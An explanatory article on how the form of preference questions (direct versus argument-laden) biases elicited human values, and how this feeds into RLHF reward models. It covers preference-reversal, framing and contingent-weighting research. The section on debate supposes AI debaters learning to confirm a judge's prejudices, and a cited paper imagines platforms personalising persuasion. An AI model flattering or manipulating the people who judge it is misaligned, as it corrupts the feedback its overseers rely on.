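# Direct preference questions and reasoning-targeted questions: how the form of a question affects the accuracy of elicited human values

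## Two ways of asking people what they value

Developers who want an AI system to do what people want often try to find out what that is by asking them. Getting people to state their preferences or values by asking them questions is called elicitation. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) compared two ways of wording these questions. A direct preference question, such as "Do you prefer A or B?", asks only which option a person prefers or, in a variant, how good a single option is. A reasoning-targeted question, such as "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?", asks for a preference together with, or after, reasons for and against it. Irving and Askell suggested that direct questions "may be less accurate".

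Askell used a bicycle example to explain the idea in a talk in London in 2018. A buyer is choosing between a red road bike and a blue fixie (a bike with one fixed gear) that costs $100 less. If she hears only the direct question, she may choose by price or colour. Suppose that riding on the local hills matters more to her than $100. When she is told that the red bike is easier to ride there, she connects this fact to something she already cares about and picks the red one. Most people would call this later answer the better one. But the statement could just as well have been that the blue bike is $100 cheaper, which is also true and might lead an undecided buyer to choose the blue one.

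### From answers to a trained system

The wording matters to AI developers because they use the answers to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators whom the developer pays or recruits say which of several AI outputs they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to their answers, which predicts which output people would prefer, and then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

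The modern version goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good or say that they could not compare them, and they took three to five seconds on the average pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same steps to the language model GPT-3, using a team of 40 contractors and rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A fairly small group's answers can therefore change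 a system a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it in the stage that shapes style and other hard-to-quantify preferences, while other methods handle tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

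To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a judge picks output A over output B. The reward model gives the two outputs the scores r_A and r_B, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. In training, the developer already has the judges' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable.

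Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B when they answer directly. The best-fitting score for A is then about one point higher than the score for B, and training pushes the system towards outputs like A. If only 27 of the same 100 choose A after reading a sound argument, A's score is about one point lower than B's, and training pushes the system the other way. The formula has no term for the question the annotators answered, so any effect the question had on their answers is included in the scores and can't be distinguished from the quality of the outputs.

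Averaging more answers reduces noise but not format bias. Noise is variation between a person's answers to the same question that has no consistent direction, while format bias is a systematic shift in answers caused by the form of the question. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, however large the gap between the clips. This is a sensible correction for slips, but it doesn't correct for a question that pushes most people in the same direction.

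Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the error in real preference data pushes results in a consistent direction. In tests on two preference datasets, when they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These are large changes, but they don't show which set of verdicts is closer to what people value. There is less evidence on how the form of a question affects the answers. Lambert writes that researchers have not studied well how subtle changes in an interface affect its users, and he lists as an open question whether pairwise comparisons, the standard format, capture preferences as intended.

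### Why a direct answer might be wrong

Whether a person can be mistaken about what she prefers depends on what one means by values. Irving and Askell mean, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. Without the correction, a person would value whatever she picked, and no answer could be inaccurate. The correction makes her answer an estimate of the one she would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think (philosophers call this reflective equilibrium).

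It is hard to avoid such questions by writing the values down as rules. Askell showed why with the principle that one should not harm people needlessly. Pushing someone over while shaking his hand breaks this rule, whereas pushing him out of the path of a car does not. Nearly everyone can tell the two apart, but hardly anyone could write a definition that covers every such case. Asking people to judge particular cases avoids this problem, but the results then depend entirely on those judgements, and Irving and Askell gave four reasons to distrust them.

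One problem is bias, which includes systematic errors of reasoning (cognitive biases) and systematic distortions of moral judgement (ethical biases), such as favouring one's own group. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, mentions two ways the task itself can bring out bias: judgements of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the word "morally", and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

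People also lack knowledge. Most annotators, for example, do not know enough about medicine and law to judge whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice. Even with all the facts, people have a limited ability to think a question through. Nobody can work out the best transit system for a city, for instance, in the time it takes to answer a survey item.

The last reason is that some answers are correct only within a community. Irving and Askell's example is the trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. Players in another community might say that a trustee should return a different amount.

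Including an argument in the question helps with some of these problems more than others. An argument can expose a bias, if the person is willing to hear it, or supply a missing fact, though she may have no way of checking it. It can also lay out steps that she could follow but would never have found alone, which is where Irving and Askell saw the most promise. In the trust game, what matters is asking the right people the right question, and it is hard to see what an argument would add unless it includes the local norm.

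### Fast and slow thinking

The worry about bias is based on a theory from psychology. Irving and Askell expected direct answers to reflect mainly Type 1 thinking, which they described as fast heuristic judgement. They wanted answers that combined it with Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. The buyer in the bicycle shop uses Type 1 thinking when liking the look of the blue bike and Type 2 thinking when imagining the ride home up the hill.

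The psychologists' own definitions are narrower. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines Type 1 processing as autonomous and not requiring working memory, the limited store that holds information while a person uses it. Type 2 processing requires working memory and supports reasoning about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which Type 2 processing may then change. Type 1 is usually faster, but speed is not part of the definition, so the three to five seconds that contractors spent on each pair of clips do not prove that they relied on Type 1. Evans and Stanovich also count it as a fallacy that Type 1 always causes the errors and Type 2 always gives the right answers. Slow thinking can be wrong, and people can use it to defend a bad first answer.

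Experimenters can separate intuition from deliberation by asking for two answers to the same problem. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning among French speakers, participants gave a first answer within three seconds while holding a pattern of four dots in memory, which left little room for deliberation. Then they gave a second, slow answer. According to the research that *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews, most people who give the correct, analytical answer after rethinking had already given it the first time, and time pressure and memory load only slightly reduce how often people give analytical answers.

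These experiments used reasoning problems, so their results may not carry over to questions about values. If they do, giving annotators more time would do little by itself, and any advantage of a reasoning-targeted question would have to come mostly from the content of the argument.

### A hypothesis, and the case for testing it

None of this is evidence that reasoning-targeted questions work better. Irving and Askell wrote only that such questions "may" work better, reported a few informal trials, and called on social scientists to run proper experiments. People would stand in for the AI systems in those experiments, because the systems of the day could not yet argue in ordinary language.

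Irving and Askell also described how the idea could fail. They mainly had in mind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges who won. A debate could improve the answer of a biased judge who is willing to adjust, but it could worsen the answer of a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, because the debaters would learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell guessed that arguments help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it, though they admitted that this was only intuition. The main question for them was whether ordinary people are above that threshold.

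### Four kinds of reasoning-targeted question

The phrase "in light of argument S" does not specify who supplies the argument or whether anyone answers it. At least four different questions fit the description, and good results with one are only weak evidence that the others work.

A researcher can ask for the person's own reasons, as in "Which bike do you prefer, and why?", so that no outside party steers the answer. Askell thought this could also reduce the number of questions needed, which matters if training takes millions of answers. Once a system has learned that people like to eat only a certain amount at a meal, it doesn't need to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. She granted that direct questions could teach the same thing, only more slowly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related case from a study of laypeople's choices in hypothetical kidney allocations.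 The choices were unstable over several days, and choices alone could not explain why, so the paper recommends also collecting the reasons behind them, though the study did not test this.

People may be bad at saying what motivates them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared preferences that people wrote as prompts for an AI agent with preferences inferred from their choices. Inferences from as few as two choices predicted as well as the prompts did, largely because people had trouble translating their preferences into prompts. People also misjudged which method was more accurate and often picked the worse one. Writing a prompt takes the same skill as listing reasons, though the two are not quite the same.

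A researcher can instead supply one argument, which is the literal reading of the 2019 wording. The argument can give the person facts they lacked. But it also gives whoever chooses S a lot of influence over the answer, as the bicycle example showed, and the researcher can't tell from a changed answer alone whether the person learned something or merely went along.

Supplying arguments on both sides is meant to limit that power. Irving and Askell gave the example of a choice between Alaska and Bali for a holiday. Bali looks attractive until someone points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. If the question included only that argument, the traveller would choose Alaska. But an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali is still possible. This reply corrects the answer only if someone thinks of it and the traveller can tell a good reply from a merely confident one.

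Finally, a researcher can show people a conflict between their answers and a principle they accept. This does not require any new fact about A or B. Askell imagined someone who learns that a decision of hers was biased, does not want to be biased, and gives a new answer. She can restore consistency by changing her answer, dropping the principle or making an exception to it, and consistency alone is not a reason to choose one of these over another.

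## What makes an answer about values accurate

Researchers can't easily tell which of two questions about values gets more accurate answers, because they have no known correct answers to compare the responses with. In a 1990 experiment, for example, the economists Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Every student would leave with either a mug or cash, so both groups faced the same decision, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap looks irrational, since hearing "this mug is yours" is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12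 is too low.

### Six ways to check an answer

There are at least six ways to check whether an answer about values is accurate, and an answer can pass any one of these checks and still be wrong.

The simplest way to check an answer about values is to ask again. If a student says today that she would sell her mug for $7, then says $3 next week, and nothing else has changed, at least one answer was inaccurate. Repeating the question can reveal random error, but a student who thinks of the mug as hers may say $7 every time, and her consistency isn't evidence that the mug is worth $7 to her.

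A researcher can also vary the form of the question while keeping the options the same, as the mug experiment did. In another study that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, they picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than after lunch. Such comparisons detect the influence of the wording or the setting, but they miss errors with other causes. For example, a worker who wrongly believes that Mars bars are healthier than apples will make the same mistake whatever the time of day.

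A broader check is whether an answer is consistent with the person's other answers. Someone who picks x over y, y over z and z over x can't be following a single ranking. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, note that at least one of the three choices needs correcting, but that the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Consistency is also little evidence of accuracy, since a manager who favours applicants from his own ethnic group can still rank all the applicants consistently.

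Facts can sometimes show that a choice is mistaken. Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these choices are mistakes because it is safe to assume that people prefer to pay less for the same thing. They see no comparable ranking for mugs or snacks. When the facts aren't enough, a researcher might turn to experts, but experts have their own values. A patient might understand every risk of an operation and follow her surgeon's advice to have it. If she minds a long recovery much more than the surgeon assumed, her answer is wrong for her even though it matches the surgeon's advice.

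How satisfied people are later can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, such as a holiday that the traveller turned out to hate. But a report of satisfaction is also an answer to a question, and Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their happiness depend on which part of life they are thinking about. A person can also be satisfied because someone has shaped what she wants. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the possibility that a platform learns which emotional states keep people engaged and personalises its persuasion accordingly. Its users might be pleased with what they get, but the paper argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which it ties to commitments that people hold with good information and can still revise. This objection relies on a view about what makes a life good, so it will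 not persuade a reader who thinks that only satisfaction matters.

Finally, a researcher can show a person her own inconsistent answers and ask whether she wants to change any of them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with students' choices about hypothetical retirement investments. This check can find errors that the person herself recognises, and it lets her decide which answer to change. Its main weakness is the demand effect, in which people change their answers to satisfy the person asking. A student may make her answers consistent because she guesses that the experimenter wants her to. People can also sincerely endorse a wrong answer. The manager, for example, might see from his record that he favours his own group and approve of doing so.

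### Bias and noise

A little algebra shows what these checks can and cannot measure. Let v be a person's considered preference, meaning the preference she would hold after correcting her errors and weighing the relevant reasons. For the mug, v is a sum of money. Then

answer = v + b + e

where b is the format bias of the question and e is noise, which averages zero over many askings and has variance σ². The error in one answer is b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Since e averages zero, the middle term does too, which leaves

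expected squared error = b² + σ²

Suppose the mug is really worth $5 to a student. The selling question raises her answers by $2 on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $1, so its expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. Suppose another question raises her answers by only $0.50 on average, but with a standard deviation of $2. Its expected squared error is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The second question is slightly more accurate, but someone who judged the two by the stability of their answers would choose the first.

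Averaging makes the difference between the two questions' errors much larger. The mean of n independent answers has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so with 100 answers the first question's error falls only from 5 to 4.01, while the second's falls from 4.25 to 0.29. Bias therefore matters more than noise for anyone who collects a lot of answers, as AI developers do.

Asking the same question again cannot detect bias, because subtracting one answer from the other cancels both the value v and the bias b, leaving only the difference between the two noise terms. The noise may also look smaller than it is, because people sometimes remember their first answer and repeat it.

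Comparing two wordings shows only the difference between their biases. In the mug experiment that difference was about $4, if one treats the two groups' medians ($7.12 for selling and $3.12 for choosing) as the answers of a single typical student. If the mug is worth $7.12 to her, only the choosing question is biased. If it is worth $3.12, only the selling question is biased, and if it is worth $5, both are biased, in opposite directions. A gap between the answers to a direct question and a reasoning-targeted question could likewise come from bias in either question or in both.

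For a choice between options A and B, v can stand for how much more A is worth to the person than B. If B is worth $1 more to her, but the question adds $3 in favour of A and the noise is small, she will pick A almost every time, so her answers will be consistent but wrong.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance of the students' response errors fell by 70% between their first choices and the end of a second session some weeks later. They found no systematic change in how cautious the students were on average, though this estimate was imprecise. Reconsidering seems to have removed much of the noise without pushing the answers in one direction. But the calculation assumes that people's true preferences follow expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, so a student who truly wanted to depart from the theory would count as making errors.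 The comparison also couldn't detect a bias that was the same in the first and last answers.

### Partial standards

Researchers can sometimes measure a bias without knowing v. Irving and Askell give the example of an experiment in which employers received résumés that differed only in the name, which most people would agree should not affect who gets a reply. They called this a partial source of truth. Nobody knows whether the employer should call a particular candidate back, but the right answer is the same for both names. Subtracting one response rate from the other therefore cancels the unknown right answer and leaves the effect of the name. If adding an argument to the question makes that effect smaller, the argument has removed some bias, though perhaps not all of it. Removing the effect entirely would still not show that the answers are right, because an employer who throws every résumé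 away also treats both names the same.

This approach depends on people agreeing about which influences are illegitimate. Agreement is easy to reach about a candidate's name or the hour at which someone orders next week's snack. It is harder to reach about owning the mug, since a student might say that she has grown fond of hers.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, treat tests of economic choices in a similar way. They stop counting a choice as evidence of what the person values if it fails a test, but passing shows only that the choice avoided the fault that the test looks for. They consider false alarms worse than misses, because a second test can catch what the first one missed. They also see a limit to what any test can prove. A researcher can show that people drink too much soda because they have false beliefs about the health risks. But if someone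 knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact could prove her wrong.

### Reflective equilibrium as the ideal

The full standard, which would give v itself, is reflective equilibrium. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to explain how people can justify principles of justice. A person starts with judgements she made under good conditions, leaving out any she made while she was upset or stood to gain. She looks for principles that fit these judgements, and when the two conflict, she can revise either. Suppose she believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that it would be right to miss a lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital. She'll probably add an exception to the principle. If she notices that she excuses her own broken promises but nobody else's, she may keep the principle and judge herself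 more strictly. She keeps revising until her principles and judgements agree.

Irving and Askell's version adds unlimited knowledge and thinking time, and they suggest that developers could use it to define an aligned AI system. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even under these conditions. Nobody can meet the conditions, so real answers can't be checked against the ideal ones.

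An experimenter can bring a person somewhat closer to ideal conditions for answering, for instance by giving her more facts or time, and assume that her answers become more accurate as she gets closer. Benjamin and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and admit that it may not hold. It would fail, for example, if a person had two biases that cancelled out, one raising her valuation of a mug by $2 and the other lowering it by $2. An argument that removed only one of them would make her answer less accurate.

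### The inner rational agent

More fundamentally, people may not always have a considered preference to find. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes. But nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences would be complete and consistent.

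Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect slow, deliberate thinking, which the previous section called Type 2, to produce a full set of preferences on its own. They argue that this kind of thinking evolved later than the fast kind and seems mainly to support it.

Infante and colleagues give the example of a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is the same as Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh one against the other, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct way to do this. If he can't rank the two and feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever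 is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

If we insisted that a rational person must have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had held it all along without knowing it. In the notation above, v would be undefined for this choice, so it would make no sense to ask how biased Joe's answer was.

### How Savage corrected his choice

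The statistician Leonard Savage left an unusually clear record of why he changed his mind. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two pairs, and his choices contradicted an axiom of his own theory of rational choice. Savage later reversed one of them and wrote that he had corrected an error. Dietrich and colleagues reconstructed his reasoning to identify the error.

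Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In the pair where he changed his mind, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he considered only the first 11. If one of those came up, one gamble paid $500,000 for certain, while the other gave him ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000 in that case, and because the choice made no difference otherwise, he concluded that he should prefer that gamble overall. He reversed his earlier preference, though he still felt some attraction to it.

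Only the step about preferring the gamble overall is reasoning in the usual sense. Savage's preference for the certain $500,000 was as intuitive as his original choice, and he formed it because he had described the gambles differently. In the original choice, Dietrich and colleagues found no mistake of the kind behavioural economists look for. Allais had written out the odds and the prizes, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them or lacked self-control. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage approved of the ticket description, which matched the structure of his theory, and so endorsed the preference he formed while using it. Another person could follow every step and then drop the new preference instead of the old one.

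Savage drew a comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage counted the temptation as the error. Dietrich and colleagues reply that Savage never explained why the second way of looking at the price is the right one, since the man might just as well decide that he is too careful about small sums.

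An argument in a reasoning-targeted question can work the same way, by leading a person to describe the options to herself differently. She may sincerely prefer her new answer, but that doesn't show the argument uncovered a preference she already had.

### The reply, and choices people could improve

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. As Benjamin and colleagues report his view, a purified preference describes what matters most to an actual person, who can accept or dispute the description. He gave the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one. He argued that her own beliefs and goals are enough to conclude that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *'On the Econ within'* that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner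 rational agent.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) avoids this disagreement by defining a person's purified preferences as those of a version of her whose attitudes are consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to her real ones. This definition doesn't describe how her mind works, so it needs no hidden agent. It handles the sugar binges well, because changing one intention would make the woman consistent. But sometimes several changes would be equally small. A person who picks x over y, y over z and z over x could become consistent by reversing any one of the three choices, and the definition might not determine which one. Joe's case has the same problem, since he could settle on either cake or fruit.

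Bernheim and colleagues take a more practical approach, calling a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could always find the best option would choose differently. Researchers judge the choice by the person's own aims and look for places where she misunderstood her options or failed to pick the best one.

Experiments with more than 4,000 people tested three methods for finding such choices. One typical task offered $14 for certain or a ticket from a bag in which half the tickets paid $30 and half paid nothing. Across the tasks, the certain sum was a dollar above the average payout about as often as it was a dollar below, so someone who cared only about the average would take the certain sum about half the time. In tasks of this kind, participants took it 74% of the time.

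To find out whether this caution came from confusion, Bernheim and colleagues had participants fill in a table of the chances and prizes before choosing. Those who filled it in correctly took the certain sum 75% of the time, and those who made mistakes took it 67% of the time, so misreading the gamble doesn't explain the caution. But the method missed a substantial share of wrong choices in similar tasks without risk, where the right answer was just the larger sum.

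The other two methods were meant to catch more mistakes, but their results contradicted each other. Under the first, caution counted as a mistake because people showed the same pattern of choices in the riskless tasks. The second used low confidence as a sign of a mistake, which led to the opposite conclusion, that the lack of caution was the mistake. Neither method was very reliable. The similar pattern in the riskless tasks mostly disappeared among participants who understood that no risk was involved, and low confidence often meant only that people doubted their luck or found the options about equally good.

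These results support a limited version of the reply. Researchers can say what it means for a choice to be wrong by a person's own standards, and they can show it fairly convincingly when she has misunderstood a fact. Infante and colleagues also accept that this kind of mistake occurs with energy tariffs. Neither side has a reliable way to show that a well-informed person has misjudged her own values.

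### Accuracy if there is no hidden preference

Economists were divided on this question before AI developers faced it. According to *Preference Identification* (2018), some believe that a person has a preference and consults it when she chooses, while others hold that preferences are just choices. For the second group, talk of a preference between two things is meaningless if the person never chooses between them.

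If Infante and colleagues are right, accuracy can still mean the absence of particular errors. An answer is inaccurate to the extent that it depends on a false belief, a miscalculation or an influence the person herself rejects. A reasoning-targeted question is then better than a direct one if it removes more of these errors than it adds. Experiments can test this without assuming v exists, and the partial standards described above are designed for such tests.

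Accuracy can also mean successful prediction, but then the researcher has to say what the answer should predict. Joe's answer to a quick direct question may better predict what he will take from the cafeteria counter tomorrow, while his answer to a question that includes arguments may be a better guide to how he would vote on what the cafeteria serves.

For some choices, the accurate report is that the person has no settled preference. The mug experiment would then support a range from about $3 to about $7 for the typical student, with no figure in that range more correct than another. A reward model would still give the mug a single score, which would depend on which question the developer asked. Irving and Askell suggested that when people disagree, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the decision to further human deliberation. The same rule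 could apply when one person's answers conflict and she sees no reason to change any of them.

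## How a direct preference question shapes its own answer

To answer "A or B?", a person has to read the options, think of reasons for and against them, decide how much each reason matters, and turn the result into an answer. The form of the question can affect each of these steps. The buyer in the bicycle shop reads about the colour, type and price of each bike, but not about the local hills, so she'll consider the hills only if they come to mind. If they do, she has to decide whether easier riding is worth $100, perhaps for the first time. Finally, she may have to pick a bike, name a price or give a score out of ten, and these answers require different kinds of thinking.

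Psychologists call the result a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms while answering, based on what the question draws attention to. It can be sincere and still change when the question changes.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

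Asking people to choose between bets and asking them to price each bet are both direct preference questions. Earlier work had suggested to Lichtenstein and Slovic that people rely mostly on the probabilities when they choose and mostly on the amounts of money when they set prices. They therefore predicted that many people would choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot.

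In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, without playing for real money. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. For six pairs that had no bets in common, their answers divided as follows:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
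| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. If a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices, the safe bet would score 0.04 points above the long shot. If they fitted it to the prices, the long shot would score about 2 points above the safe bet.

The reversals don't seem to come from indifference between the bets. The students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and those who chose the safe bet gave an average of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't.

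Random mistakes can't explain the pattern either. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, whichever task he is doing, and sometimes makes mistakes in choosing or pricing. The four percentages in the table then determine p(1 − p), which comes to 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data.

In a second experiment, students saw 49 new pairs and stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less common, mainly because buyers didn't overprice the long shots as sellers had (the sellers' prices averaged $3.56 above expected value). The larger number of pairs also showed that students' choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. The more a student could lose on the long shot compared with the safe bet, the more often students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82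 across the pairs), but the losses made no difference to the prices. The relative size of the long shot's prize affected the prices (0.55) but not the choices (−0.03).

The last experiment was much smaller, but its 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. Each student chose and priced every bet three times, with reminders of his earlier answers, and only the final answers counted. The rules of the sale made it best for him to name his true price. Even so, 11 of the 14 made the predicted reversal at least sometimes, and six of them did so every time they had chosen the safe bet.

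Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with one student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he was asked. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would not have revealed the inconsistency, because he always chose the safe bet and always priced the long shot higher.

The researchers proposed that pricing gives people an obvious starting point, the amount they could win, which they then lower to allow for the odds and the possible loss. They don't lower it enough, and this matters most for a long shot. Choosing has no such starting point. One student who had overpriced a long shot said that when he priced it he "wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29", which were his odds of winning. The students also saw the bets side by side when choosing but one at a time when pricing, and another student said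 that his assessment of a bet changed when he was no longer comparing it with something. Whether options are seen together or separately also matters in hiring decisions.

In the interviews, the experimenter explained to students how their answers could cost them money. The student above, for example, should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then own no bet, just as he did at the start, but have 150 fewer points. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing this argument, and two refused. The experimenter pressed harder on those who resisted, so some students may have changed their answers because they thought the experimenter wanted them to.

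Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't conclude that the students were irrational. Rough methods save effort, and few people outside an experiment try to exploit them. But a researcher who asks two reasonable questions to find out which bet the students value more gets opposite answers.

### Weights that change with the question

*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) found a similar effect with ordinary options such as athletes and gift packages. In one task, students compared two baseball players, one with the better batting average and the other with more home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and the students filled it in so that the players would be equally valuable to their teams. Later they had to choose between the two.

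In one study, 101 students chose between options they had judged equally valuable, in ten pairs. If the options really were equal to them, about half of their choices should have gone to the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. Instead, 78% of their first choices did, ranging from 64% to 88% across the pairs. A week later, 80% of the students, on average, made the same choice again. Slovic suggested that people choose in ways they can easily justify to themselves and others. But a reason that is easy to give may not have caused the choice, since people in choice blindness experiments even defend choices they didn't make.

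More recent, pre-registered experiments on the *prominence effect in healthcare priority setting* found the same tendency among 1,348 people, including experts and members of the Swedish public. Participants first adjusted pairs of treatments until they considered them equally good. When they then had to choose, the public picked the treatment with the lower health risk over the cheaper one 92% of the time and the experts did so 84% of the time, so expertise evidently did little to prevent the effect.

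In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed a general explanation. A person values an option by multiplying its score on each attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the option's scores on two attributes, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which add up to 1. In the standard theory of choice, the weights depend only on the person. In contingent weighting, they also depend on how she has to respond, and people put more weight on the more important attribute when they choose than when they match or rate.

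As an invented example, suppose that an annotator is judging two AI replies. Reply A scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for friendliness, while reply B scores 60 and 100. When she has to choose, she gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and friendliness 0.3:

A = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75

B = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72

She chooses A. When she rates each reply separately, she gives the attributes equal weight:

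A = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65

B = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80

B now scores well above A, even though the replies and her opinion of their accuracy and friendliness haven't changed. If w is the weight on accuracy, A scores 40 + 50w and B scores 100 − 40w, so A wins only when w is above two thirds. A developer would train the system towards accuracy if they collected her choices, but towards friendliness if they collected her ratings. The formula doesn't show which weights are right.

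Change-of-process theory is an alternative to contingent weighting. It holds that people see the probabilities and prizes the same way in both tasks but combine them differently, adding when they rate how attractive a bet is and multiplying when they price it. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that this theory fitted their data on risky options better. If it is right, a researcher can't convert prices into ratings just by adjusting the weights. Under either theory, the answer depends partly on the kind of response the person has to give.

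### The same options, described differently

The description of the options also affects the answer, even when the kind of response stays the same. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, give an example of this framing effect. Most people prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. But when an experimenter first gives them $100 and then makes them choose between a certain loss of $60 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, most choose the gamble. In both cases, the certain option leaves them with $40, and the gamble leaves them with $100 or nothing.

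Like the mug experiment, this example doesn't show which answers were better. Birnbaum and colleagues also studied a choice with a clearly wrong answer. Students could draw a ticket from one of two urns, each holding 100 tickets:

| Urn I | Urn J |
|---|---|
| 90 tickets pay $96 | 85 tickets pay $96 |
| 5 tickets pay $14 | 5 tickets pay $90 |
| 5 tickets pay $12 | 10 tickets pay $12 |

Urn J is the same as urn I, except that five of the $96 tickets are cut to $90 and the five $14 tickets are cut to $12, so urn I is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Yet 70% of the students who read a text description chose J. So did 72% of the students who saw bar charts, which two of the researchers had expected to make the answer obvious.

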